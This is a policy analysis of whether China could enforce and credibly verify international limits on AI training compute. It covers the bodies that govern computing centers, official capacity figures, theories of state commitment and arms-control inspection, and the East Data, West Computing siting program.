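# Chinese State Control over AI Computing Power and the Enforcement of International AI Limits

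## AI compute, AI limits and who governs them in China

AI compute consists of the specialized chips on which developers train and run artificial intelligence models, and the centers that house and power those chips. According to Chinese officials' count, China has more AI compute than any country except the United States. The Chinese state is involved in most stages of its growth. Officials guide where large computing centers are built and allocate their energy, state bodies wholly or partly own many of the companies that run them, and a regulator keeps registers of algorithms and AI models.

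An AI limit is an international commitment that caps AI development or sets conditions on it, such as a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train one model. Several groups of researchers have drafted agreements of this kind, but no government has signed one. Whether such an agreement could work depends heavily on whether Beijing could make firms and local governments in China obey it, and whether foreign governments could believe or check that Beijing had done so. Because no limit is in force, the evidence is all indirect and comes from how Beijing governs computing centers today, how its past shutdown campaigns went, and how it behaved under earlier agreements.

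### Why limits fasten on chips

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers a little each time. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Using more FLOP in training generally produces a more capable model. Data and algorithms matter too, but people can copy them onto a drive and carry them over a border, while chips are physical objects that someone has to make, buy, house and power.

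Advanced AI chips depend on very few suppliers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. An overseer who monitored these firms could in principle count nearly every new chip. The chips are also expensive. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, set aside 380 billion yuan (about $54 billion) for computing capacity and AI infrastructure, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026). They use a lot of power, too. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 Nvidia H100s, American chips commonly used as a yardstick,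 draw about 10 megawatts continuously. A campus that the Chinese company Envision opened in Inner Mongolia in August 2026 has a planned capacity two hundred times that.

The argument from a narrow supply chain applies less well to China than to other countries. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, records that in May 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning body, said the commission was guiding Chinese models to adapt to Chinese chips. HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年* reports that by August the first cluster of 100,000 AI chips built entirely from domestic technology was running in Zhengzhou. A foreign government that counted Nvidia's sales would miss those chips, but Beijing could monitor a domestic factory more easily than a smuggling route.

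In any country, compute is also an imperfect basis for limiting AI, because better algorithms need less of it to reach a given capability. Any ceiling would therefore have to come down over time, which would bring smaller sites and more actors under the limit.

### What a limit might ask of China

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four specify a ceiling on training compute. The strictest, a 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor runs above 10^22, and require clusters larger than about 16 H100s to be in monitored facilities open to inspectors. Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a cluster of 10,000 running at full rated speed would reach the 10^24 ceiling in about 28 hours. In practice, training is much slower than the rated speed, so it would take days. Two of the other proposals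 set the ceiling at 10^27, which the same cluster would take more than three years to reach even at full rated speed. The ceiling that negotiators choose therefore determines much of the difficulty of enforcement.

Under a strict international agreement, Beijing would have to stop Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others from training their next large models, make every owner of a large cluster declare it, and ensure that the chips were moved to sites where inspectors could monitor them. A looser agreement might require only the declarations. Another kind might ban one type of training at any scale, such as training a model to break into computer systems. That ban would be hard to enforce because a forbidden run and a permitted one can look the same from outside the building.

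Koopmanschap and Barten break enforcement down into what amount to three tasks of control:

- **Finding the chips that already exist.** Most would come in through declarations when the agreement began. What remained would be hidden capacity: AI compute that the authorities or inspectors do not know about.
- **Keeping new chips from escaping oversight.** Somebody has to follow each chip from the factory to a monitored center. If that works, the search for existing chips is needed only once, at the start.
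- **Stopping forbidden use of the chips overseen.** Inspectors, cameras or devices on the chips themselves could show what a center was running, and as a last resort an operator can cut the power to the whole site.

According to one technical analysis, as compute limits are lowered, finding existing chips will probably be the first enforcement task to fail, because the other two involve chips that someone already knows about. The open research it draws on suggests that satellites can identify most data centers with 10,000 H100s or more, but that smaller ones are hard to tell apart from hospitals and offices. The analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. It also does not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is where most of the difficulty with China lies. Whether a center counts as hidden also depends on who is looking.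 A city government may know of a center that Beijing has no record of, and Beijing may know of one that it conceals from foreign inspectors.

Three further terms distinguish these situations. *Enforcement capacity* is how reliably a government can make actors inside its borders obey a rule it wants obeyed. If Beijing ordered every large cluster to register and a tenth of the owners quietly ignored the order, that would show a limit in its capacity. *Credibility* is how much reason other governments have to expect a government to keep a promise. Washington might doubt a Chinese pledge to halt military AI training even if it was sure that Beijing could carry it out. *Verifiability* is how far other governments can check compliance with evidence they need not take on trust, such as a foreign inspector's meter reading at a declared data center rather than a ministry's press release. A government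 can be strong on one and weak on another. Strong control at home might even help it conceal a violation, so good evidence of Beijing's capacity does not establish that its promises are credible or verifiable.

### Who decides what

Authority over AI compute in China is spread across a good many bodies.

| Body | What it is | Its hold on AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Party center | The Politburo and its Standing Committee, at the top of the Communist Party | Sets priorities that bind everyone below |
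| State Council | The cabinet | Issues national plans and regulations, supervises the ministries |
| NDRC | Central planning body | Steers large projects to chosen regions, manages energy targets and the energy review of new projects |
| National Data Administration | Agency under the NDRC, set up in 2023 | Coordinates the planned national network of computing centers |
| National Energy Administration | Energy regulator, also under the NDRC | Oversees power generation and the grid |
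| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Regulator of telecoms, data centers and electronics | Licenses data-center businesses, publishes the national total of AI compute |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Internet and content regulator, which doubles as a Party office | Registers algorithms and the AI models offered to the public |
| Provinces and cities | Local governments | Grant land, approve many projects, pay subsidies |
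| China Telecom, China Mobile, China Unicom | State-owned telecom operators | Build and run centers and the lines between them |
| Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others | Private AI and cloud firms | Own or rent chips and train many of the leading models |

No ministry on this list could run an AI limit by itself. MIIT and the National Data Administration count computing centers, but planners and local officials have the power to refuse energy to a new one. The CAC gets involved when a developer wants to offer a model to the public, which may be long after the training run that a treaty would forbid. Chinese regulators had completed filings for 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), but these filings are not permits to train. A province has the same formal rank as a ministry,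 so disputes between them tend to go up to the State Council or the Party center. The Party and the State Council can act together when they care enough, and in April 2026 their general offices jointly issued a nationwide opinion on saving energy and cutting carbon.

Local governments often favor building more computing centers. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, benefits from the national program that steers these centers to eight hubs. According to 廉 (2026), the city spends 128 million yuan a year on a fund for computing and AI, including 50 million yuan in vouchers for users of compute. It has also set up a 3 billion yuan industrial fund and wants to become the computing valley of the world. A city with that ambition would probably be reluctant to enforce a cap on compute.

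### How much AI compute China has

China's AI computing capacity was officially 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. Xie Cun, who heads MIIT's information and communications bureau, gave the figure at a State Council press conference on 20 October, as 周 and 赵 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*. One EFLOPS is 10^18 floating-point operations per second, so the figure measures how fast all the machines together could calculate, whereas the treaty ceilings above limit the total number of operations.

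Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* gives an official count of 52 sites in China with more than 10,000 AI chips each at the end of September. A ceiling on training would mainly affect these sites, at least at today's scale. According to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院), training a large model from scratch takes a top-end cluster of 10,000 chips, while small and medium centers are enough to adapt small models or answer users' queries. However, state television gave the same count of 52 for the end of June, in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* by 古 and 杨 (2026), and national AI computing power rose by 407 EFLOPS, or 19%, over the next three months. Either all of that growth went into existing large sites and smaller ones, or the September figure is the June count repeated.

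China's official total of 2,592 EFLOPS would equal about 2.6 million H100s at that chip's rated speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, attributes only 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, in the data that Koopmanschap and Barten use. The two figures measure different things at different dates, so the gap between them is not good evidence of a secret stockpile. Epoch's count is earlier and covers frontier chips, whereas the official total could include many older and weaker ones. A thousand slow chips can add as many EFLOPS to the total as a hundred fast ones, but only the fast ones would be much use for a frontier training run.

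The total also depends on how precisely the machines calculate. A chip can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and it works faster with fewer. MIIT measures at 16 bits (FP16), as *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) notes of the June figure. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026) reports that Huawei showed a 1,024-chip machine at the World AI Conference in July, rated at 1 EFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and 2 EFLOPS with 4-bit ones. A treaty that capped EFLOPS without naming the precision would leave room for dispute.

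The official figures for China's AI compute jump oddly between June 2024 and June 2025. 刘 (2024), in *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速*, gave 76 EFLOPS for June 2024, up 65% on the year before. A year later the ministry's figure was 788, according to 环球网's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025). A tenfold rise straight after a 65% one probably reflects a change in what officials were counting more than new construction, though China may have built a great deal in those twelve months. A switch from 32-bit to 16-bit precision could account for it, since Nvidia rates the H100 about fifteen times faster at 16 bits. The figures from June 2025 onward are consistent with one another. The 177% growth that the ministry announced matches the rise from 788 to 2,185 EFLOPS over the following year, and the National Data Administration's figure of 1,590 for the end of 2025 falls plausibly between them.

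Outside comparisons provide only a limited check on the official figures. 陳's *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍* reports that in April 2026 the South China Morning Post found the ministry's total, then 1,882 EFLOPS, to be more than 6,000 times what China shows on the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Some experts wondered about a "dark pool" of computing. Jack Dongarra, a Turing Award winner whom the newspaper consulted, attributed the gap to China no longer submitting its best machines to the list and to ratings for AI work running higher than those for general computing. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the American market researcher IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur projected 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, a rise of 87.9%. That implies about 1,370 EFLOPS for 2025, much closer to the official 1,590. The projection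 gives some support to the official figure's order of magnitude, though Inspur's involvement means it is not a fully independent check.

It is less clear how much of this the authorities can observe directly and how much they know only from owners' reports. In August 2026 the NDRC said that unified monitoring covered more than 60% of the country's computing power, on a platform still in trial operation. MIIT's separate platform for sharing compute had gathered 362 EFLOPS by the end of September, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026), about 14% of the national total if both figures use the same precision. The ministry can evidently publish a national figure without monitoring all of that capacity, so part of the total must rest on filings, surveys or estimates. Any hidden capacity would be in that part, along with the ordinary errors of self-reporting in a fast-growing industry.

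## Theories of when a state's promise can be believed

Chinese officials do not directly monitor all of the country's AI compute, and foreign governments can see even less of it. If Beijing signed an AI limit, other governments would have to decide in advance how far to trust it. Political scientists and economic historians have long studied why some governments keep their promises, and they disagree about whether a government's power at home makes its promises more or less believable. Most of their work concerns royal debts, military threats or missiles, so applying it to computing centers requires care.

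### Control as an advantage

The simplest argument is that a government able to impose demanding rules on AI companies could also impose an AI limit. Chinese regulators already require companies to filter a chatbot's training data and test the model against a list of 31 content risks, including political subversion, before offering it to the public. Some researchers who study these rules infer that the same officials could make companies test whether a model helps people build biological weapons. These researchers think the officials already have the legal authority and staff, and would only need to give the order.

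At the end of 2025, none of the leading Chinese AI companies had published a safety policy like those American developers publish, and DeepSeek had released a major model without documenting any safety tests. This is weak evidence about whether the companies would obey an order from Beijing, because one would expect the same if nobody there had asked for such policies or documentation.

China's enforcement of content rules is also weaker evidence that it could enforce a limit on compute than it seems. An official can check a content rule from a desk by typing questions into the chatbot and reading the answers, whereas a cap on training applies to work inside a building, before there is a product to question. The Party also wants to control content for its own sake, but it might see an AI limit as a concession to foreigners. The comparison is good evidence that Beijing could run a testing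 or licensing system for large, well-known firms, but weak evidence that it could find a cluster whose owner wants to hide it.

### Fragmented authoritarianism

Scholars of Chinese politics have long warned that central orders change on their way down. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg gave the standard account in 1988, and it became known as fragmented authoritarianism. In this account, as Mertha (2009) summarizes it in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, the agencies and regions that enforce a policy bend it toward their own interests, and policy changes in small steps through bargaining. The Japan Forum on International Relations, a Tokyo think tank, adds that this bargaining takes place between levels of government as well as between bodies of similar rank, and that those involved consider it normal to rewrite a policy along the way.

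Mertha found that people with no formal role in a policy can join the bargaining too. Supporters of a hydropower project near the ancient irrigation works at Dujiangyan presented it as part of developing western China. Opponents called it a threat to 2,000-year-old cultural heritage, which gave the Cultural Relics Bureau, and through it the Ministry of Culture, a legitimate say. A province with a half-built data-center campus could likewise call a ceiling on AI training a threat to jobs or to self-reliance in chips, and so bring in allies with no responsibility for AI safety.

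Local officials would often have reason to try this, because their superiors reward them for growth, investment and prestige. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which the person who carries out a task has different incentives from the person who assigned it. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. They changed their behavior only after Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them. The same incentives help explain why localities have built more computing centers than they can fill. A city with a leading AI developer might delay an inspection or control what inspectors see.

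China also lacks a regulator that could overrule politicians. Some treaty proposals rely on national agencies independent enough to halt a training run or close a company, but Chinese agencies answer to Party leaders, who may want the run to continue. One critic of these proposals would drop the independence requirement and ask for competence and outside verification instead. The critic's model is China's civil nuclear industry, where regulators inside Party-led ministries work alongside international inspectors.

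It is uncertain how well the theory of fragmented authoritarianism describes China today. Scholars widely accepted it at least until the era of Hu Jintao, who led the Party until 2012, but Xi Jinping has since concentrated power at the top. The Japan Forum on International Relations' *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021) examines the question through military-civil fusion, an industrial policy that promotes cooperation between the civilian and defense sectors. Brødsgaard, a Danish political scientist, discusses a rival label, "integrated fragmentation", which puts more weight on the Party's role in holding the system together. Even in 2009, Mertha saw very little deviation from the official line on Taiwan or Tibet. Local officials would probably have little room to bargain over an AI limit if Beijing treated it as a matter of national security, and a good deal more if Beijing treated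 it as one ministry's program among many.

### The commitment problem

Fragmentation would stop Beijing from keeping a promise even if it wanted to, but other governments might worry more that Beijing would choose to break a promise it could keep.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, asked why anyone would lend money to a king, since a ruler strong enough to make his subjects honor their contracts is also strong enough to break his own. They describe two ways he can make his promises believable. He can build a reputation by consistently keeping to the rules, or he can accept rules that prevent him from breaking his word. Reputation works while he values future loans more than what he would gain by breaking his word. It tends to fail when his survival is at stake, because he then cares little about the future. It can also fail when he finds another lender, as when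 Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

The Stuart kings of the seventeenth century had a poor record of repaying loans on time. James I borrowed £111,891 for one year in 1604–05 and still owed £20,363 in December 1609. He and his son also dismissed judges who ruled against the Crown. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan and could no longer fire judges at will. Parliament had also removed two kings in forty years, so the threat of removal was credible. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in the next nine years. North and Weingast conclude that lenders trusted the government more because the king had less power to act alone.

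The English case is only partial evidence for this, because Parliament also agreed to raise enough tax to put the government's finances in order, which lenders would have welcomed under any constitution. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, replied that giving more people a veto can make a government's promises more credible, depending on what those people want. A parliament full of taxpayers who resented the lenders might have been willing to default.

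No court or legislature in China could stop the Party leadership from abandoning an AI limit, and the more fully Beijing controls its laboratories, the more easily it could order one of them to break the limit in secret. China's own chip industry may be a modern counterpart to Edward's Italian merchants. Beijing has more reason to honor an agreement that secures access to foreign chips while Chinese developers still need them, and less reason once domestic factories can replace them.

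Domestic constraints do not guarantee that a state will keep its promises to other states. A new president was able to withdraw the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. North and Weingast were also explaining a ruler's promises to his own subjects. Unlike a London moneylender, a foreign government can respond to a broken promise with sanctions, export controls or a rival AI program.

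### Whether autocrats pay for breaking their word

Another reply to North and Weingast is that autocrats have to answer to somebody too. Political scientists use the term *audience costs* for the punishment that leaders face at home when they make a public threat and then back down. Many assumed that elected leaders face much higher audience costs than autocrats, which would make democracies' threats easier to believe. A statistical study of military disputes from 1946 to 1999 challenged that assumption. It treated audience costs as depending on three conditions:

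- People at home can coordinate to punish the leader, and want to.
- They think worse of a leader who makes a threat and backs down than of one who never made it.
- Foreign governments can see that the leader might be punished.

Leading officials in a single-party state can meet these conditions. Soviet leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the support of the secret police, which he did not personally control. Under a personalist ruler, who runs the security services himself and hands out the top jobs, plotting is far more dangerous and the plotters have more to lose. The study estimated that the target of a threat had about a 27% chance of responding with military action if the threat came from a stable democracy or a single-party state, and a 48% chance if it came from a personalist regime. Other governments apparently took the threats of single-party states about as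 seriously as those of democracies.

It is unclear which group China now belongs to. Xi ended the term limit on the presidency in 2018 and has removed many senior generals, so foreign governments have less reason than in the 1990s to think his colleagues could punish him. The evidence also concerns threats, which leaders make in public, whereas a government that broke an AI limit would probably do so secretly. Colleagues who knew might well approve if it put China ahead. Audience costs would matter more if Xi had staked his own prestige on an agreement and then openly withdrew from it.

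### When cheating pays

A small model helps to separate the problem of controlling firms from the problem of trusting the state. Its numbers are illustrative and estimate nothing. Suppose a state gains G by secretly breaking an AI limit and loses L if other governments catch it, which happens with probability d. The state cheats if

G > d × L.

With G = 10 and L = 40, it complies only if d is at least 0.25.

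Longer violations are easier to deter because inspectors have more time to detect them. Suppose a state would gain 10 from a forbidden training run and lose 40 (L) if caught, so that deterring it requires a probability of detection (d) of at least 0.25. If inspectors have a 10% chance of detecting the run in any given month, they have a 19% chance of detecting a two-month run, which is too low to deter the state, and a 27% chance of detecting a three-month run, which is high enough. In a crisis the gain might rise to 30, and d would have to reach 0.75. If the gain rose above 40, even certain detection would not deter the state, which is North and Weingast's point about rulers fighting for survival. If the gain stayed at 10 but China came to depend less on foreign chips and L fell to 20, d would have to be 0.5.

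The inequality does not include the government's control over its firms, which prevents violations that the state never wanted. Suppose that twenty companies could break the limit and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so in a year. The chance that at least one does is about 64%. If stricter policing cut each company's chance to 0.5%, the chance of at least one violation would fall to about 10%. Foreign governments would have good reason to welcome that, but it would not change Beijing's own incentive to cheat. Strict control might even lower d, since a government that can silence its engineers can hide a secret program for longer.

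Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, derive a fuller version for two rival states that deal with each other repeatedly. Without inspections, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

Here λ is the chance that a secret build-up succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side notices a build-up that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value that the deal creates for both sides, k is the cost of the build-up, W is what the cheater could expect from a conflict once newly armed, and V is what it would get if caught and punished. The discount factor δ measures how much the future counts. The left side corresponds to d × L and the right side to G.

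Their model assumes that the other side learns of a successful build-up at once, because a newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining. This may not hold for AI, since a government that had secretly trained a forbidden AI model might prefer to use it quietly. With λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, the chance that cheating comes to light would then fall from 0.28, the value of the term in square brackets, to about 0.18, which in the small model is too low to deter cheating.

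### "A rogue firm did it"

If foreign inspectors discovered a forbidden training run in China and Beijing said a company had acted alone, other governments would judge that claim by how easily companies there can act alone.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the state orders a secret AI run that violates the limits. If state control is weak, and there is also a 15% chance that some firm does this without orders, the state is behind about a quarter of violations. If control is strong and the firms' chance is only 1%, the state is behind about five in six. After a violation is discovered, the state's claim that a firm acted on its own would therefore be plausible if control is weak but hard to believe if it is strong.

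Control over firms can therefore affect the state's incentives indirectly, by changing L. If foreign governments punished in proportion to their suspicion, the weakly controlled country would lose only 10 on discovery, and even certain detection would barely deter it. The tightly controlled country would lose about 33, so a detection probability of 0.3 would be enough to deter it. Strong control thus makes a promise somewhat more credible, because Beijing would have nobody else to blame. This holds only if foreign governments believe that the control is strong. Frequent news of firms evading Beijing's rules would let Beijing blame them again, whether or not it was involved in the evasion.

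Strong control can hurt an honest government, since other states might punish it for a violation that a firm committed on its own. Coe and Vaynman note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, because a state may be punished even when it complies. They describe a similar mistake over Iraq, which had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, largely because Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Beijing could lower its risk of being wrongly blamed by reporting a rogue firm before foreigners found it, since a government that had ordered the violation would be unlikely to do so.

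### The transparency–security trade-off

Because so much depends on detecting cheating, inspections are the obvious remedy. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections affected only the chance of catching a cheat, some deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the other side could respond to cheating as quickly as it would to open arming without a deal, and both sides would save money in the meantime.

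Real inspections also reveal things that the other side could use in a conflict, such as the layout of a base or the weakness of an army. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors must see enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but not so much that their government would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the deal. If no level of access meets both conditions, no agreement is possible, even if both states would benefit from one.

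They test the idea on Iraq, on the great powers between the world wars and on the Cold War. In the 1920s and early 1930s the powers limited their large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to limit aircraft, because a civilian factory could switch quickly to bombers and only inspectors could have checked whether it had. Britain resisted inspections partly to conceal how few supplies it had. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realized that it could not accept them at its own sites. The treaty that followed relied on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

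The cases fit the theory well, though Coe and Vaynman knew the outcome of each when they chose it. An alternative explanation is that the governments did not want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes this point about present-day rivals, arguing that both sides must be open to an agreement before anyone can work out how to enforce it.

China would be a hard case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. They expect the trade-off to be worse in closed states, where an inspector learns more that is not already public, and at sites that the government runs. State-owned operators run many Chinese computing centers, and one center may serve a bank, a ministry and a military research institute. Civilian and military uses are hard to separate in almost any technology, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which governments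 want to limit a rival's weapons without giving up valuable civilian uses. A campus with 100,000 chips, like an interwar battleship, takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. A cluster of a few hundred chips is closer to an aircraft factory. A strict limit that covered small clusters would therefore need the most intrusive inspections, which Beijing would have the most reason to refuse.

Better inspection methods could ease the problem if they revealed little beyond whether a data center was complying. A neutral inspectorate could also help if both sides trusted it. Iraq is a discouraging precedent, because the CIA reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams there.

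### What would count as evidence

Each of these arguments leads to expectations that China's record could bear out or contradict.

| Argument | What we should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong control helps | Firms and localities obey costly central rules quickly and keep obeying after attention moves on | Widespread evasion of rules that Beijing clearly cared about |
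| Fragmented authoritarianism | Local figures differ from independent measurements, and violations return once a campaign ends | Provinces accept losses of investment without bargaining or delay |
| Commitment problem | Beijing keeps agreements while they are cheap and breaks them when the stakes rise or it no longer needs the other side | Beijing keeps a costly promise that it could safely have broken |
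| Autocratic audience costs | Senior officials suffer politically when China breaks a public commitment | Leaders break public commitments and keep their standing |
| Attribution | Other governments blame Beijing for violations by Chinese firms, more so in tightly controlled industries | Other governments accept the rogue-firm explanation even where state control is tight |
| Transparency–security trade-off | Beijing accepts inspectors at civilian sites and refuses them where military or political secrets are close by | Beijing refuses inspections that would reveal nothing sensitive, or accepts intrusive ones at sensitive sites |

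Success in shutting down an industry at home would support only the first of these arguments.

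## Rules on siting and connecting computing centers

Chinese ministries publish many plans and opinions about computing centers, and outsiders can study these texts more easily than any other part of Beijing's control. The texts can show which office may refuse a project and what operators must report and to whom, but not how often officials use those powers or whether operators obey. A strict registration rule would therefore be equally consistent with the view that strong control helps and the view that local officials bend central orders, because the two views differ over what happens after ministries publish a rule.

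Five-year plans, opinions and action plans mostly set goals for lower offices, and many carry no penalties. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) about the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), describes such plans as high-level guidance that gives officials flexibility in carrying it out.

The central government has repeatedly called for orderly construction of computing facilities, an indirect sign that the instruction has probably not been followed everywhere. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued that October by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and five other bodies, told four regions to build computing facilities "in an orderly manner". The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 also called for orderly construction, and on 11 September the State Council again asked for an orderly layout,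 Xinhua reported. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) described a nationwide scramble for data centers in July 2026, with towns and counties winning investments from some major cities.

### Eight hubs and ten clusters

East Data, West Computing, the program that steers computing centers to chosen regions, began in February 2022. Most demand for computing is in the east, where land and power are expensive. The west has plenty of both but few customers. Planners designated eight hub regions. Four are in populous areas around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, and the inland pair of Chengdu and Chongqing. The other four are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. Inside the hubs, planners marked out ten clusters, smaller zones for the largest centers. They have since added three areas where they coordinate computing with the power supply.

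Planners want eastern centers to handle work that needs an immediate response, such as autonomous driving, and western ones to handle storage and model training. The program therefore moves training, the activity an AI limit would cap, into a few inland regions. Prensa Libre's *China construye grandes centros de datos lejos de Pekín* cites research by the energy analysts BloombergNEF showing that more than half of China's data-center projects are now in the north and northwest. The model developers DeepSeek and Z.AI are building sites of a gigawatt or more there. A gigawatt would power roughly a million H100s.

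Beijing influences where computing centers are built mainly through incentives. A hub gains investment and preferential access to digital infrastructure, and in return its centers have to meet targets for utilization, energy efficiency and clean power. Qingyang, a city in Gansu, had no large server halls when planners chose it in 2021. By the end of 2025 its capacity exceeded 110 EFLOPS, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026), and local planners expected more than 200 by the end of 2026. One project now under construction there would add as much as 108 EFLOPS, Xinhua reported in July.

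Officials often cite the share of national AI compute in the eight hubs, which was more than 80% at the end of March 2026. The figure is weak evidence of state control, because the hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where companies would have built many centers anyway. Qingyang is better evidence, though cheap power and a cool climate would have drawn some developers west without a government program. In both cases officials were offering companies something they wanted, whereas enforcing an AI limit would require officials to refuse companies something they want.

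The 2023 action plan includes one condition that could lead to refusals. MIIT promised to monitor the share of racks that hold equipment and to require a stronger justification for new projects in areas where that share is below 50%. The provision does not specify which office judges the justification or what happens to a developer who builds anyway. The NDRC, which runs the hub program, was not among the six bodies that issued the plan. In 2023, it and other ministries issued separate opinions on the program and on a national network to link the centers. Those opinions are the policy basis for the technical standards that experts are now drafting, according to *China's National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting.

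### Who can refuse a project

Provinces and cities approve many projects themselves, so a developer turned down by one locality may find another that wants the investment. A requirement for central approval would prevent this. BloombergNEF reported in September 2026 that Beijing now requires large projects to get national approval before construction begins, to limit speculative and duplicate investment. Prensa Libre's one-sentence account of the claim does not identify the rule, the approving office or the size threshold for large projects.

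The official accounts from those months do not settle the matter. Xinhua's report of the State Council's September meeting covers layout, monitoring, and the joint planning of computing and power, but mentions no approval requirement. The cabinet also wanted market mechanisms to play a larger part. In June the NDRC's spokeswoman, Li Chao, said that market forces would be decisive in building the network, according to Science and Technology Daily. A market-led policy could include a license for the very largest sites, but requiring one for sites in general would fit it poorly.

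Alternatively, BloombergNEF may have meant the energy-saving review that large projects already need, in which officials approve a project's expected energy use before construction. If so, Beijing has tightened an existing power rather than acquired a new one.

A rumor from July is even less certain. *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026), a briefing from the policy consultancy Trivium China, reports that the NDRC and MIIT were rumored to have circulated guidance restricting the types of data center that local governments may build. If the rumor is accurate, the guidance would mostly affect city-backed projects, and not necessarily a campus that Alibaba or DeepSeek builds for itself.

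Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium China, gives firmer evidence of Beijing's intentions in the DigiChina collection. She reads the Five-Year Plan's wording on orderly construction as reasserting central authority over where capacity gets built, after local governments rushed to build without regard to demand or the local grid. The July and September reports fit that reading, but they are too weak to establish that an official in Beijing can now stop any large center by withholding approval.

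Even if confirmed, an approval rule would apply to buildings rather than to the chips that an AI limit has to track. Operators replace their machines every few years, so an owner could swap the ordinary servers in an approved hall for AI chips without any construction, if the power supply were sufficient. To be useful for an AI limit, the rule would have to cover refits and expansions as well as new sites, and private firms as well as local governments.

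### The national computing network

Planners also want to link the centers, so that a customer in Shanghai can use idle machines in Ningxia. People's Daily explains that such a network sends data and tasks to wherever suitable machines are free, rather than transmitting computing power as a grid transmits electricity. Urgent work such as remote surgery would get priority, while training large models could wait.

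By the end of 2025, builders had laid 145 trunk lines between the hubs, and a signal from any province could reach the hubs within 20 milliseconds, according to Li Chao. She said the technology and the arrangements for monitoring and scheduling still needed breakthroughs.

**Monitoring** is the more advanced of the two. A test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, displays live data on the distribution, workload and utilization of computing resources. It covers the ten clusters and some sites outside the hubs. At the end of March 2026 it had connected 1,370 of China's 1,882 EFLOPS of AI compute, or about 72%, according to CGTN (2026), the state's international broadcaster. The other 510 EFLOPS would equal about half a million H100s at rated speed. The hubs held more than 80% of the total, or at least 1,500 EFLOPS, so at least 130 EFLOPS of hub capacity was not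 connected.

Coverage may have fallen by August, when the NDRC put it at more than 60%. If connected capacity stayed at 1,370 EFLOPS while the national total rose to 2,185 by the end of June, the share would have dropped to 63%. Companies may have been building centers faster than officials could connect them. The NDRC may also have been counting ordinary computing as well as AI computing, in which case the two percentages are not comparable.

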